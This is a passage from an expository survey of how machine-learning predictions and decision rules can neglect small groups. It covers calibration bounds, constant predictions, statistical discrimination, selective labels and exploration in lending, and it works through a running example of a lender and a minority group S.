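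For these results, Cunningham and Delany counted yes-or-no predictions, which can exaggerate the effect on the underlying scores. A model that gave every woman a score of 0.11 would be right about women on average, but with a cut-off of one half it would predict that no woman earns more than $50,000. The effect also depends on the method. When Cunningham and Delany added an artificial under-represented group to two small datasets and ran seven standard methods at their default settings, four predicted too few favourable outcomes for the group, while the three based on decision trees did not. They expected tuning to improve the four considerably.

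### Where people direct their attention

Employers and landlords also have limited time, and there is direct evidence of how they divide it. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *Attention Discrimination*, which the *American Economic Review* published in revised form in 2016, begin with a simple model. A decision-maker accepts or rejects an applicant of unknown quality q. Accepting yields q, and rejecting yields a fixed amount R. At first the decision-maker knows only the applicant's group, whose members have an average quality of μ. Reading the application takes effort and gives a noisy signal y of the applicant's quality, after which the best estimate is

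ξ × y + (1 − ξ) × μ.

The weight ξ lies between 0 and 1 and increases the more carefully the decision-maker reads. A decision-maker who reads hurriedly relies mostly on the group average.

Reading an application is worthwhile only if it might change the decision. If a group's average μ is far above or below R, it probably won't, so attention falls as the distance grows. In a selective market, which Bartoš and colleagues call "cherry-picking", every group's average is below R and most applicants fail. The group with the worse reputation is further from R, so its applications get less attention and its good candidates have less chance of overturning the presumption against them. In a "lemon-dropping" market, where most applicants succeed, the group with the worse reputation is closer to R, so its applications get more attention, and closer reading mainly reveals reasons to reject them. In both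 markets, the uneven attention widens the gap in acceptance rates.

Group S is like a poorly regarded group in a selective market, since its average of 0.54 is below the cut-off. Suppose instead that 400 of its 500 members were good risks. The average would be 0.78, and a lender without rent records would approve everybody. The records would again be worth 400 units, because the lender could avoid a loss of 4 units on each of the 100 bad risks. But looking more closely at S would now take loans away from 100 people, whereas with the original average it would give loans to 200 people who would otherwise have none.

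To test the model, Bartoš and colleagues answered real advertisements with emails from invented applicants. They varied the applicants' names and included a link to a personal web page or CV to record who clicked. The table gives the results for the emails with a link.

| Market | Applicant's name | Opened the page or CV | Invited the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech rentals | Majority | 33% | 72% |
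| Czech rentals | Roma or Asian | 41% | 49% |
| Czech jobs | Majority | 63% | 14% |
| Czech jobs | Asian | 47% | 5% |
| Czech jobs | Roma | 66% | 8% |
| German jobs | Majority | 81% | Not measured |
| German jobs | Turkish | 75% | Not measured |

Landlords looked at minority applicants more often, and employers mostly looked at them less often, as the model predicts. In the German experiment, the link to the CV led to an error message, to test how hard employers would try to see it. When the applicant had a majority name, 31% of employers wrote back to ask for the CV again, compared with 19% when the name was Turkish. Employers also made less effort with applicants who said they had been looking for work for a year and a half, which suggests that any discouraging first signal can have this effect.

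Some results fit the model less well. Czech employers opened the CVs of Roma applicants as often as those of majority applicants, but invited them less often. Closer attention did not seem to harm minority tenants. When landlords had only a name, they invited 78% of majority applicants and 41% of minority applicants. Adding the link raised the minority figure to 49% and narrowed the gap from 37 percentage points to 23. The rental market may therefore be an intermediate case, with the minority's average a little below the landlords' threshold and the majority's well above it, where the model predicts that extra attention helps the minority. Bartoš and colleagues acknowledge that landlords and employers differ in many ways besides selectivity, but consider selectivity the simplest explanation.

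Group size has no effect in this model. An application takes the same time to read whether it comes from a small group or a large one, just as a data company that charges per applicant charges the same for each. The experiments are good evidence that people put effort where they expect it to be worthwhile, but not that they neglect small groups for being small.

Neglect may also cause a group's low reputation. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination*, by Echenique and Li, models an employer for whom assessing workers takes effort. The employer may study one of two initially identical groups in a way that favours it. Members of the other group then have less reason to invest in skills, which confirms the employer's low expectations. Under some conditions, the employer prefers this outcome to any other.

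Some inattention does not come from a calculation of this kind. *Racial Attention Deficit* describes white Americans who rated Black peers as less competent than white peers and were less likely to follow their example, even when doing so would have led to a better decision. People who ignore useful information to their own detriment are not saving effort, and making that information easier to obtain would not necessarily change their behaviour.

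### When a low average loss protects every group

Two mathematical results show that minimising average loss, with no fairness requirement, can produce well-calibrated scores even for groups that the developer never considered. These results contrast with the argument so far, which suggests that a model with excellent average performance may be treating small groups badly.

Hardt co-wrote the first of these, four years after his essay on unfairness in big data. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, measure a predictor's excess risk against the best possible use of both the recorded features and group membership. They define a group's *calibration gap* as the average distance between its members' scores and the outcome rate among members with the same score. For squared loss, they prove that

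calibration gap of a group ≤ 2 × √(excess risk / group share).

The bound holds for any predictor, however the developer trained it and whether or not it uses group membership. A similar bound holds for logistic loss, the other common choice.

The proof uses the same weighted sum as the argument for neglect. With squared loss, the excess risk equals the average squared distance between the predictor's scores and the best possible scores. S cannot contribute more than the whole of this average, so the average squared distance within S is at most the excess risk divided by S's share. The square root of that bound limits the average distance within S. The calibration gap cannot exceed this limit, because errors among people who share a score can cancel out but cannot grow. The factor of 2 lets the bound also cover a related measure, the *sufficiency gap*, which is how much the outcome rate at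 a given score changes once the group is known.

Dividing by group share makes the guarantee much weaker for small groups. With an excess risk of 0.001, the bound is 0.065 for a group that makes up 95% of the population and 0.28 for one that makes up 5%. A gap of 0.28 could mean that people with a score of 0.8 repay only about half the time. The true worst case for calibration alone is about half the bound, which is still large. For example, a lender that scored everyone in S 0.14 too low and everyone else perfectly would have an excess risk of just under 0.001.

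Liu and colleagues also prove that no learning method can do much better in the worst case. They construct a population in which, with n training records, some group with share p has a calibration gap of at least the order of 1/√(pn), even though the overall excess risk is only of the order of 1/n. Since pn is roughly the number of records from that group, this is the usual penalty for having few records. Each part of the population has its own coefficients, so the model does not have to fit one part worse to fit another better, and the lower bound therefore shows the harm from scarce data alone.

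Low excess risk is a demanding condition. For squared loss, Liu and colleagues split excess risk into three parts. Two correspond roughly to variance and bias, and the third is what the lender loses because the features do not fully reveal a relevant group. They conclude that ordinary training gives group calibration if there is enough data, the model is rich enough, and the features approximately predict group membership.

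Their experiments support this. They fitted logistic regression, a standard linear model for probabilities, to census records on 48,842 people. They divided the scores into ten bands and, within each band, compared the share of high earners between men and women and between racial groups. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped in every band, even when the model did not use sex or race. Using fewer features or a stronger regularisation penalty raised both the average loss and the sufficiency gap, while more training data reduced both. In records on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, more training data also reduced the gap for race, but the gap for sex stayed at about 0.03.

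Overlapping intervals are less reassuring for small groups, since an interval based on few cases is wide and will overlap with almost any other. Still, the pattern supports the main claim. A rich model with plenty of data was reasonably calibrated for most of the groups examined, and calibration got worse when capacity or features were deliberately restricted.

The second result concerns multicalibration, which requires calibration within many groups at once. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had observed that a predictor close enough to the true probabilities is automatically multicalibrated, but they thought the true probabilities would usually be too complicated to learn. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a result that does not assume the true probabilities can be learned. A neural network is a model made of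 many simple units, called nodes, that each combine the outputs of others. For any tolerance α and any size k of the networks used to pick out groups, the theorem covers every network size n with at most (k + 2)/α exceptions. At each size covered, a network whose squared loss is within ε of the lowest possible for n nodes is multicalibrated to within √(α + ε) for every group that a k-node network can pick out.

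The proof starts with a network whose scores are wrong in a way that some k-node network can detect. The size of this violation is β, which for a simple group is the group's share multiplied by its average error. Adding a suitable multiple of the detecting network to the scores lowers the average loss by at least β². The corrected predictor is a neural network with only k + 2 more nodes. If networks with k + 2 more nodes cannot do much better than the best network of the current size, then β² must be small. Adding k + 2 nodes can make a big difference at only a limited number of sizes, because the lowest possible loss starts no higher than 1, never rises as networks grow, and cannot fall below zero.

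This guarantee is also weaker for smaller groups. Suppose that k = 100, the tolerance limits violations to 0.01, and training reaches the minimum. The average error can be at most 0.0105 for a group with a 95% share, but as much as 0.2 for a group with a 5% share. Lowering the 5% group's limit to 0.01 requires reducing the permitted violation to 0.0005, which raises the number of network sizes that may be exceptions from about 1 million to about 408 million.

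In another version of the theorem, Błasiok and colleagues remove the exceptions by adding a penalty for each node, like the decision tree's penalty for complexity, so that k + 2 extra nodes add α to the loss. If a correction for S lowers the average loss by less than α, the network that minimises the penalised loss may leave it out. The smaller the group, the smaller α has to be to prevent this, and the larger the network may have to be.

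Błasiok and colleagues assume unlimited data and computing power, and they do not show that the usual training methods find a network close to the minimum loss. They knew of no experiment that had measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets. A group also gets no protection if the recorded features do not identify it. They warn against concluding that low loss automatically makes a model fair. They do suggest that a manager who rewards low loss is to some extent rewarding multicalibration, since correcting any miscalibrated group would lower the loss further. But correcting scores that are 0.2 too low throughout S would lower the average loss by only 0.002, while the same correction for the majority would lower it by 0.038, so a team that ranked a long list of possible improvements by their effect on the average would get to S late.

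### Which resources have to be scarce

The two theorems are compatible with the argument for neglect. The theorems apply to a developer who has enough of every resource, and the weighted sum determines which groups go without when a resource is scarce. Neglect therefore requires a scarce resource, and anyone who claims that a particular model neglects a group should be able to name that resource.

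The scarce resource could be training records or model capacity. A shortage of capacity is probably easier to fix. Correcting the lender's shared coefficient for rent records takes only one more number, which a flexible model trained on plenty of data would find without help. The problem remains when a developer keeps a model simple so that people can understand it, applies a heavy regularisation penalty, or has to use the same rule for everyone. Computing time can also run short, since both theorems require a loss close to the minimum and a developer may stop training or tuning well before that.

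Missing features are harder to fix, because both theorems measure a predictor only against the features the lender already has. If the lender never buys the rent records, a score of 0.54 for everyone in S is the best possible prediction from the available data. It has zero excess risk and is perfectly calibrated, so neither theorem reveals the problem. Before training began, somebody decided not to buy the records, either because they judged 400 units too little to justify the cost or because they had no time to consider it.

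## Giving everyone in a group the same score

Without rent records, the lender in the running example gives all 500 members of group S a score of 0.54 and refuses them, including the 200 good risks. A score that is the same for every member of a group is a *constant prediction*. It may distinguish the group from other groups, but it doesn't show which members are more likely to repay.

If the lender has to use one score, the group's average is the natural choice. Suppose that a fraction m of the group repays and everyone scores c. The expected squared loss is then

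m(1 − m) + (c − m)².

The first term does not depend on c, and the second is zero only when c equals m. In S, a score of 0.54 gives a loss of 0.248, while a score of 0.40 would give 0.268. A learning algorithm that cannot distinguish between the members will therefore give them all the average score, even if nobody intended to treat them alike.

The score is also correct for the group as a whole. Of the 200 members with a good rent record, 180 would repay, and so would 90 of the other 300. That makes 270 out of 500, or 54%.

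### Calibration and telling people apart

An auditor who suspected the lender of treating S unfairly might start by checking calibration. S has only one score, and it exactly matches the group's repayment rate, so the lender would pass. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a lender could use the group average to discriminate while staying perfectly calibrated, and Liu and colleagues call such a score "pathological" for the same reason. Gopalan and Hu (2025) note in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that always predicting the average is perfectly calibrated, and so is predicting everyone's true probability. Calibration alone does not separate these two predictors, though any reasonable loss function would.

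Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, divide the loss in a way that makes the difference visible. For squared loss,

average loss = calibration error + grouping loss + remaining uncertainty.

*Calibration error* is the average squared distance between each score and the outcome rate among the people who share it. *Grouping loss* is the average squared distance between that outcome rate and those people's true probabilities. The remaining uncertainty is noise, which would remain even if each person's score were their true probability. In one example, half of a population has a true probability of 0.9, half has 0.1, and everyone is given a score of 0.5. The calibration error is zero, but the grouping loss is 0.16.

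The table applies the formula to S, measuring true probabilities against whatever information the lender holds at the time.

| Rent records | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Remaining uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not bought | 0 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| Bought but not used | 0 | 0.086 | 0.162 | 0.248 |
| Bought and used | 0 | 0 | 0.162 | 0.162 |

Calibration error is zero in every row. The total loss is the same in the first two rows, so we cannot tell from it whether the lender lacks the information or is ignoring it. Gopalan and Hu note more generally that a large loss can mean either that outcomes are inherently random or that they follow a pattern too complex for the model.

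A common repair for bad scores is recalibration, which replaces each score with the outcome rate observed among the people who received it. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that this can remove calibration error but not grouping loss, because people who shared a score before still share one afterwards. Reducing grouping loss requires a new score that uses more of the available information.

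Other measures show directly how well scores separate people. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) describes Murphy's 1973 decomposition of squared loss. One of its terms, *resolution*, measures how much outcome rates vary between people with different scores. A constant prediction has a resolution of zero and, counting ties as half, an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Scores based on the rent records would raise these to 0.086 and 0.79 in S. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) argues that calibration within each group is fully compatible with an equal AUC across groups, so an auditor can ask for both.

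Low resolution or a low AUC shows that the scores are uninformative, but not that better scores were possible. To show that, an auditor needs the grouping loss, which depends on true probabilities that nobody observes. *Beyond calibration* (2022) gives a method for estimating a lower bound on the grouping loss. The method divides people who share a score by their recorded features and compares the outcome rates of the resulting subgroups. An auditor who divided S by rent record would find outcome rates of 0.9 and 0.3 among people who all scored 0.54, but could do this only if somebody had obtained the records.

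### Which side of the cut-off

The lender refuses the whole group if the constant prediction is below the cut-off and approves everyone if it is above. In the table, the number of good risks in S varies, while their repayment probability stays at 0.9 and everyone else's at 0.3. The last column shows the profit the lender misses by not using rent records, before subtracting the cost of buying them.

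| Good risks among 500 | Everyone's score | Decision | Mistakes | Profit forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 | Refuse all | 100 good risks refused | 200 |
| 200 | 0.54 | Refuse all | 200 good risks refused | 400 |
| 300 | 0.66 | Refuse all | 300 good risks refused | 600 |
| 350 | 0.72 | Approve all | 150 bad risks approved | 600 |
| 400 | 0.78 | Approve all | 100 bad risks approved | 400 |

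Among the groups that the lender refuses, the one with the most good risks suffers the most wrongful refusals. With fifty more good risks, the lender approves the whole group, and 150 unwise loans replace 300 wrongful refusals. Those loans can also harm the people who get them. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that borrowers who default face fees, penalties and more trouble getting credit later.

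A decision-maker could exploit this effect. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to turn away black applicants, who live mostly in areas with high default rates. Within each area, black and white applicants default equally often. If the bank bases its scores on the area alone and ignores income and credit history, the scores are calibrated for both races, and the bank can refuse nearly all of its black applicants, though it loses money by refusing the creditworthy ones. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

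Deliberately giving everyone in a group the same score can also favour that group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes a decision-maker who ignores the differences between white defendants awaiting trial and labels them all average risk, so that even the dangerous ones go free. The paper states that its authors were unaware of any evidence that an organisation had deliberately left out information. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that inexperienced designers can produce the same result by accident.

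Averaging scores within a group can even make a model look fairer to an auditor who checks only false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and supposed that a court would detain anyone whose risk was above 25%. The false positive rate was higher for black defendants than for white defendants, meaning that the court would detain a larger share of those who would not go on to reoffend. The researchers then merged larger and larger sets of low-risk and high-risk black defendants and gave everyone in a set its average score. Only about 21% of black defendants were rearrested for a violent offence, so averaging moved many scores below the cut-off. The false positive rates of the two races became equal once the AUC for black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57. By then, the court would be detaining black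 defendants by chance rather than because they were the riskiest.

### Statistical discrimination in economics

Economists were studying how uncertainty pulls judgements towards a group's average long before machine learning became common. The best-known model is from Edmund Phelps's *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), which Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out and criticised. An employer wants to know a worker's skill but sees only a test score y, which includes some random error. The best estimate of the worker's skill is

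(1 − γ) × α + γ × y,

where α is the average skill in the worker's group and γ is the reliability of the test, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. The formula that Bartoš and colleagues use for hurried readers of applications has the same form.

Suppose two groups both have an average skill of 50, but the test has a reliability of 0.8 for the first group and 0.4 for the second. A worker who scores 70 gets an estimate of 66 in the first group and 58 in the second. A worker who scores 30 gets an estimate of 34 in the first group and 42 in the second. The noisier test hurts strong workers and helps weak ones. If its reliability fell to zero, the prediction would be a constant 50 for everyone in the group.

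Aigner and Cain did not count this as discrimination against a group, because the underpaid and overpaid workers balance out. They defined economic discrimination against a group as average pay that is out of line with the group's average productivity. They also questioned Phelps's assumptions. In most of his paper, he assumed that black workers had lower average ability and that the test was a more reliable guide to their skill, but evidence on the SAT suggested that it was less reliable for black students.

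A cut-off removes the balance. In Aigner and Cain's most extreme case, black and white workers have the same range of abilities, but the test measures ability perfectly for white workers and not at all for black workers. Because of a high minimum wage and the cost of hiring, the employer takes only workers it expects to be better than average. It hires half of the white workers and none of the black workers, although it has no prejudice against them. Aigner and Cain thought this model suited college admissions better than the labour market. It also suits the lender, which accepts or rejects applicants without adjusting loan terms to their scores.

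Uninformative tests can lower a group's value to employers even when there is no cut-off. *A characterization of "Phelpsian" statistical discrimination* (2018) models a firm that uses what it knows about a worker to choose a suitable task. The firm may so value workers from one group more highly because its test, perhaps designed with that group in mind, reveals more about their skills.

Statistical discrimination and the neglect of a small group both use a group average in place of knowledge about individuals, and a cut-off can turn that into unequal treatment. But Phelps's employer has to accept the test as it is and makes the best use of it, whereas a developer who neglects a group has some control over how informative the scores are. Bartoš and colleagues connect the two ideas by letting the decision-maker choose how carefully to look.

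Phelps's model also does not depend on group size, though group size may affect how long the problem lasts. Aigner and Cain considered employers who dislike uncertainty and so pay less to workers whose skill is harder to judge. They doubted that this could explain much of the pay gap, partly because a large gap should create a market for tests better suited to the disadvantaged group. Such tests are less likely to be developed for a small group, because designing a test is another fixed cost.

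### When a single score is unfair

A constant prediction is sometimes reasonable. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a deliberately artificial example in which someone forecasts rain a year ahead for ten winter days, giving each day a 0.8 chance in city A and a 0.2 chance in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that the forecast has hurt tourism, because A's sunny days were just as sunny as B's but were given a much higher chance of rain. If tourists stay away whenever the forecast chance of rain is above one half, they miss every sunny day in A and none in B.

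These error rates are as unequal as they can be, yet the forecaster did nothing wrong, because nobody could have known a year ahead which days would be sunny. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the general point that when true probabilities are distributed differently in two groups, applying the same cut-off to both will usually produce different error rates, even if every score is as accurate as possible. Unequal error rates are therefore weak evidence of neglect. The mayor would have a better case if the forecaster had never looked at past records showing that some of those days were usually dry in A.

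When a set of people does better than its scores predicted, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues similarly ask how to tell whether the learner failed to learn something it could have or the people were lucky. They hold the learner responsible for every set of people it could have identified efficiently from its data, and only those sets. In S, 270 people would repay, and 180 of them have a record of on-time rent. The other 90 have no such record, so they look the same in the data as the 210 people without one who would default. Better learning from this data could help the 180 but not the 90.

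If no rent records existed, the lender could not be blamed for failing to separate the members of S, and it would lose 800 units by approving all of them. Complaining that the lender used a broader group than it needed to is more defensible than objecting, as some critics do, to judging anyone by a group's average. The economist Lester Thurow defined statistical discrimination as judging people by the average characteristics of their group and not by their own. Aigner and Cain quote this definition and ask whether a test score is a person's own characteristic or just membership in the group of people with that score. A score of 0.9 for members of S with a good rent record is also a group average.

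*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) gives another reason to object, even when no better prediction is available. It argues that decision-makers should inflict harm only after taking due care to find out whether a rule suits the person. They should consider how much relevant information the rule uses and how uncertain it is, and require more information and less uncertainty when the possible harm is greater. On this view, giving everyone in a group the same score might justify refusing someone a small loan but not keeping them in prison.

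In other cases, a decision-maker could tell the members of a group apart by paying for more information. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2019) describes a lender with $2,000 that wants to do as much good as possible. A loan costs $400. Five applicants have full credit histories, and a loan to any of them is worth $750. Another eight have no formal history, and a loan to one of them is worth $500 on average. If the lender relies on these averages, it makes five loans to the first group, worth $3,750. But for $50 each, it can find out which of the eight loans would be worth $1,000 and which would be worth nothing. Screening all eight costs $400 and should identify four good candidates. The lender can then spend the remaining $1,600 on loans to those four, worth $4,000, so every loan goes to the group with the lower average.

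Cai and colleagues also ran a simulation with German data on 1,000 people, 28% of whom did not own their homes. They assumed that the lender at first knew only that 60% of these non-homeowners were creditworthy, so it had to give them all the same score. A repaid loan was worth $1,000 to society and a default cost it $200. The lender had $150,000, enough for 150 loans of $1,000 if it screened nobody, and at least $50,000 of the benefit had to come from loans to non-homeowners. Without screening, a loan to a non-homeowner chosen at random was worth $520 on average, so the lender had to make about 96 of them. Screening at $100 a person raised the total benefit from $102,000 to $119,000. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the simulation treated a model's estimates as the true probabilities, and the model had learned from the same 1,000 people.

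These lenders aim to maximise social benefit, while the lender in the running example aims for profit. If rent records cost it 1 unit per member of S, it would pay 500 units to gain 400, so it would not buy them. But if each of the 200 good risks valued a loan at more than half a unit, the combined benefit to the lender and borrowers would exceed the cost of the records. The charge of unfairness is strongest when a small expense to the lender would prevent a larger loss to the people it refuses, as it would here.

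When data is scarce, a developer may also have a good statistical reason to give everyone in a group the same score, provided the differences within the group are small. Suppose the lender has the rent records, but they predict repayment much less well than in the running example, with repayment rates of 0.576 for members with a good record and 0.516 for the rest. Using one score for everyone in S adds only 0.0009 to the squared error, while estimating two rates instead of one from 25 past borrowers adds about 0.01. The single score is more accurate until the lender has records on about 280 borrowers from S. With the original rates of 0.9 and 0.3, two scores are far more accurate even with 25 borrowers.

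People also defend coarse scores because they are easier to understand. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that every simple prediction function in their model has a more complex alternative that is both more efficient and more equitable. Their model assumes the averages are known, so it leaves out the estimation error that can favour a coarse score when data is scarce. Their result is a strong argument against coarse scores when data is plentiful and simplicity is the only reason for using them.

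They also prove that simplifying a score creates an incentive to use group membership against a disadvantaged group. Suppose people with a good rent record repay with probability 0.9 and everyone else with probability 0.3, in either group. In one group 80% have a good record, and in the other 40% do. A lender that sees the records gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group. If it drops the records to keep the score simple, group membership becomes useful, because the average repayment probability is 0.78 in the first group and 0.54 in the second. A lender with a cut-off of 0.7 would then approve everyone in the first group and refuse everyone in the second.

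## How decisions keep small groups out of future data

So far, the lender has learned from past borrowers who were a random sample of its applicants. Once it acts on its own scores, it sees repayments and defaults only from the people it approves. It gives everyone in S a score of 0.54 and refuses them all, so its next batch of training data contains nobody from S.

Researchers call outcomes that appear only after a favourable decision *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, which used bail as its main example. A court that detains a defendant before trial never learns what that person would have done if released, just as a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

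Missing outcomes can far outnumber recorded ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications from 2012 in the public files of LendingClub, an American online lender. The company made 53,367 loans and rejected the other applications, so 86% have no repayment outcome. All the loans went to applicants with a credit score of at least 660, so the files contain no direct evidence of how people with lower scores would have repaid.

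### How a low score survives

Suppose the lender approves 6,000 members of the majority each year and adds their outcomes to its original 500 records, 25 of which came from S. S's share of the training data falls from 5% to 0.4% after one year and to 0.04% after ten. The standard error for S is still 0.10, and any rule that S has to share with the majority will fit S even worse.

Chance errors also stop cancelling out. In the version of S where 400 of the 500 members are good risks, the average repayment rate is 0.78 and the lender would benefit from approving them all. But with data on only 25 past borrowers, there is about a 17% chance that their repayment rate falls below the 0.7 cut-off. The lender then refuses the whole group and never sees the repayments that would correct its mistake. If a lucky sample instead makes a group of bad risks look safe, the lender approves them, sees the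 defaults and lowers their scores, so the errors that remain over time are mostly underestimates.

An audit of approved borrowers can easily miss this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites findings that testing credit models on approved applicants systematically misstates the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that one common fairness measure, *equality of opportunity*, fails completely on such data. It compares the proportion of applicants who would repay that the lender approves in each group. Among people already approved, that proportion is 100% in every group, so the measured gap is always zero.

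An auditor could fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the measured gap between two groups' repayment rates then differs from the true gap by

r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀,

where r is a group's refusal rate and ε is the average error in the predictions for its refused members. If the lender refuses everyone in the better version of S and predicts a repayment rate of 0.68 instead of 0.78, the whole error of 0.10 enters the measured gap. The same error for refused members of the majority would contribute only 0.037, because the lender refuses only 37% of them. The audit is therefore least reliable for the group that the lender refuses most often.

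### What a trial costs and earns

The lender could learn about S by lending to some of its members anyway. Suppose rent records are now free, but the lender's old files don't contain them, so it doesn't know how well they predict repayment in S. It makes 100 trial loans to randomly chosen members. About 40 of these borrowers have a good rent record, and 36 of them repay. Of the other 60, 18 repay. The lender earns 3 units on each of 54 loans and loses 7 on each of 46, for an expected total loss of 160 units.

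The results show that members with a good rent record are worth lending to. The lender approves the 200 members of the next cohort of 500 who have a good rent record, and earns 400 units. Its net gain is then 240 units, and each further cohort adds 400.

A lender that considers only the current cohort never runs the trial, because the trial loses money and refusing everyone costs nothing. A lender that also values later cohorts usually runs it. If the lender expects just one more cohort, it should run the trial if it values a unit of profit from that cohort at more than 0.4 units today. If it expects an endless series of cohorts and discounts each by the same factor relative to the one before, it should run the trial if that factor is above about 0.29. Neglecting the group can therefore lower the lender's own total return. In the mortgage example of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, by contrast,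 the lender neglects S because doing so is profitable.

These calculations assume that the trial will reveal something useful, which the lender can't know beforehand. If the lender thinks rent records matter in S with probability q, the trial is worthwhile for one later cohort when q is above 0.4, and for ten later cohorts, without discounting, when q is above 0.04.

Group size matters because learning about a small group takes as many trial loans as learning about a large one. If S had 50 members in the same proportions, approving its 20 good risks would earn only 40 units per cohort, so the lender would need four later cohorts to recover 160 units. A smaller trial of 25 loans would cost only 40 units on average and, as with the 25 past borrowers considered earlier, would usually be enough to show that people with good rent records are worth lending to.

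### When other firms can use the results

Even a far-sighted lender may decide not to run a trial if its rivals can see the results, since they could then lend to the good risks in S without having paid to find them. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) studies an extreme version of this in hiring. Each firm hires one worker, and all later firms learn how skilled that worker was. Because a firm hires only once, it gains nothing from experimenting and hires whoever looks best.

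This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who faces slot machines with unknown payouts and must decide how often to play the one that looks best and how often to try the others. In the model, a worker's skill depends on observable characteristics, such as exam results, and on chance. Firms estimate the link between characteristics and skill separately for each group. The firms have no prejudice and the two groups are identical, so any lasting difference in treatment comes from how the firms learn.

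If each round brings one candidate from each group, the firms eventually correct their mistakes. Sometimes the majority candidate is weak enough that an undervalued minority candidate looks better, and that hire improves the estimate for the minority. Komiyama and Noda prove that the total skill lost, compared with always hiring the best candidate, grows roughly with the square root of the number of firms, so the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero.

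The result changes when the majority supplies more candidates. With one minority candidate per round, a single characteristic and N firms, having more than log₂ N majority candidates creates a substantial risk of what Komiyama and Noda call *perpetual underestimation*, in which no firm hires from the minority again after an initial sample. For 1,000 firms, ten majority candidates are enough. The risk arises because a minority candidate must look better than every majority candidate to be hired. If each majority candidate has a one in ten chance of looking worse than the undervalued minority candidate, the minority candidate gets the job in one round out of ten against one rival, but only once in ten billion rounds against ten independent rivals.

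Each round of their simulations had two minority candidates and between two and 100 majority candidates. Over 4,000 runs, perpetual underestimation was rare when the two groups were equal in size and became more frequent as the majority grew. Group size has a direct effect here, unlike in the attention model of Bartoš and colleagues, because candidates compete for a single job. Loan applicants do not compete in this way when the lender has enough money for every good applicant.

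The result depends on firms making separate estimates for each group. Since the groups are identical, a firm that pooled its records would learn about the minority from every majority hire. Komiyama and Noda defend the assumption by noting that, in practice, the same characteristic can mean different things in different groups. For example, they cite research showing that recommendation letters for women in medicine differ systematically from those for men.

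### Learning only from approved borrowers

A single lender can also get stuck with too strict a rule, however much data it collects. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, study a lender that starts with such a rule and retrains repeatedly on the borrowers it approved. They prove that the lender will never reach the best rule if its updated rules never approve anyone the previous rule would have refused. Some common learning algorithms change a rule only in response to errors on the training data, so they leave it as it is when every approved borrower repays as predicted.

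The researchers illustrated the problem with American credit scores and a hypothetical bank that, like the lender here, breaks even at a repayment rate of 0.7. The bank first lends to everyone above a cutoff score, then fits a standard model to the outcomes. When the cutoff was 650 or higher, the model's decisions were practically useless to the bank. The researchers used a large sample to rule out a shortage of data as the cause. The harshest starting cutoffs still led to equal approval rates for black and white applicants, so an auditor who checked only those rates would have found nothing wrong.

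*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a starker example, in which everyone in the population would repay. A feature splits applicants into groups of 90% and 10%, and the model can raise one group's scores only by lowering the other's. A lender that starts with a slight preference for the smaller group approves only that group, sees all of them repay, and strengthens the preference as far as the model allows. If it had seen everyone's outcomes, it would have scored the two groups equally. The lender rejects 90% of the population, so selective labels can harm large groups too.

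Kilbertus and colleagues recommend giving every kind of applicant some chance of approval and weighting each outcome by the inverse of that chance. If the lender approves 100 of the 500 members of S at random, each member has a one in five chance, so each outcome counts five times and S regains its full weight in the training data. In a milder version, the lender approves everyone it expects to be profitable and randomises only among the rest, with a lower chance for lower scores.

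Kilbertus and colleagues tested these rules in a simulation of 200 rounds of release decisions, using defendant records from Broward County. A fixed cut-off did slightly better at first, but the exploring rules soon overtook it. After round 100, they were also ahead on average benefit since the start, even counting their early mistakes. They also released white and other defendants at more similar rates. The simulation treated the records as the full truth about everyone, though the researchers acknowledge that the records themselves are probably affected by selective labels.

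### Exploration with a limit on bad loans

A bank is unlikely to accept heavy losses in its first few years to get better data later. In *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024) therefore limit, in each round, the proportion of approved people who turn out to be bad risks.

Suppose the cap on defaults is 15% of approved loans. The lender divides applicants into familiar types, whose outcomes it has seen often enough, and unfamiliar ones. For the familiar types it uses a trained model with a stricter limit, say 7.5%, which leaves room to explore by approving some unfamiliar applicants. For every 1,000 familiar applicants it approves, it can approve 88 unfamiliar ones. Even if all 88 default, along with 75 of the familiar applicants, that makes 163 bad loans out of 1,088, or just under 15%. Once the lender has explored a type enough, it treats that type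 as familiar. It can also explore more among groups it has rarely approved.

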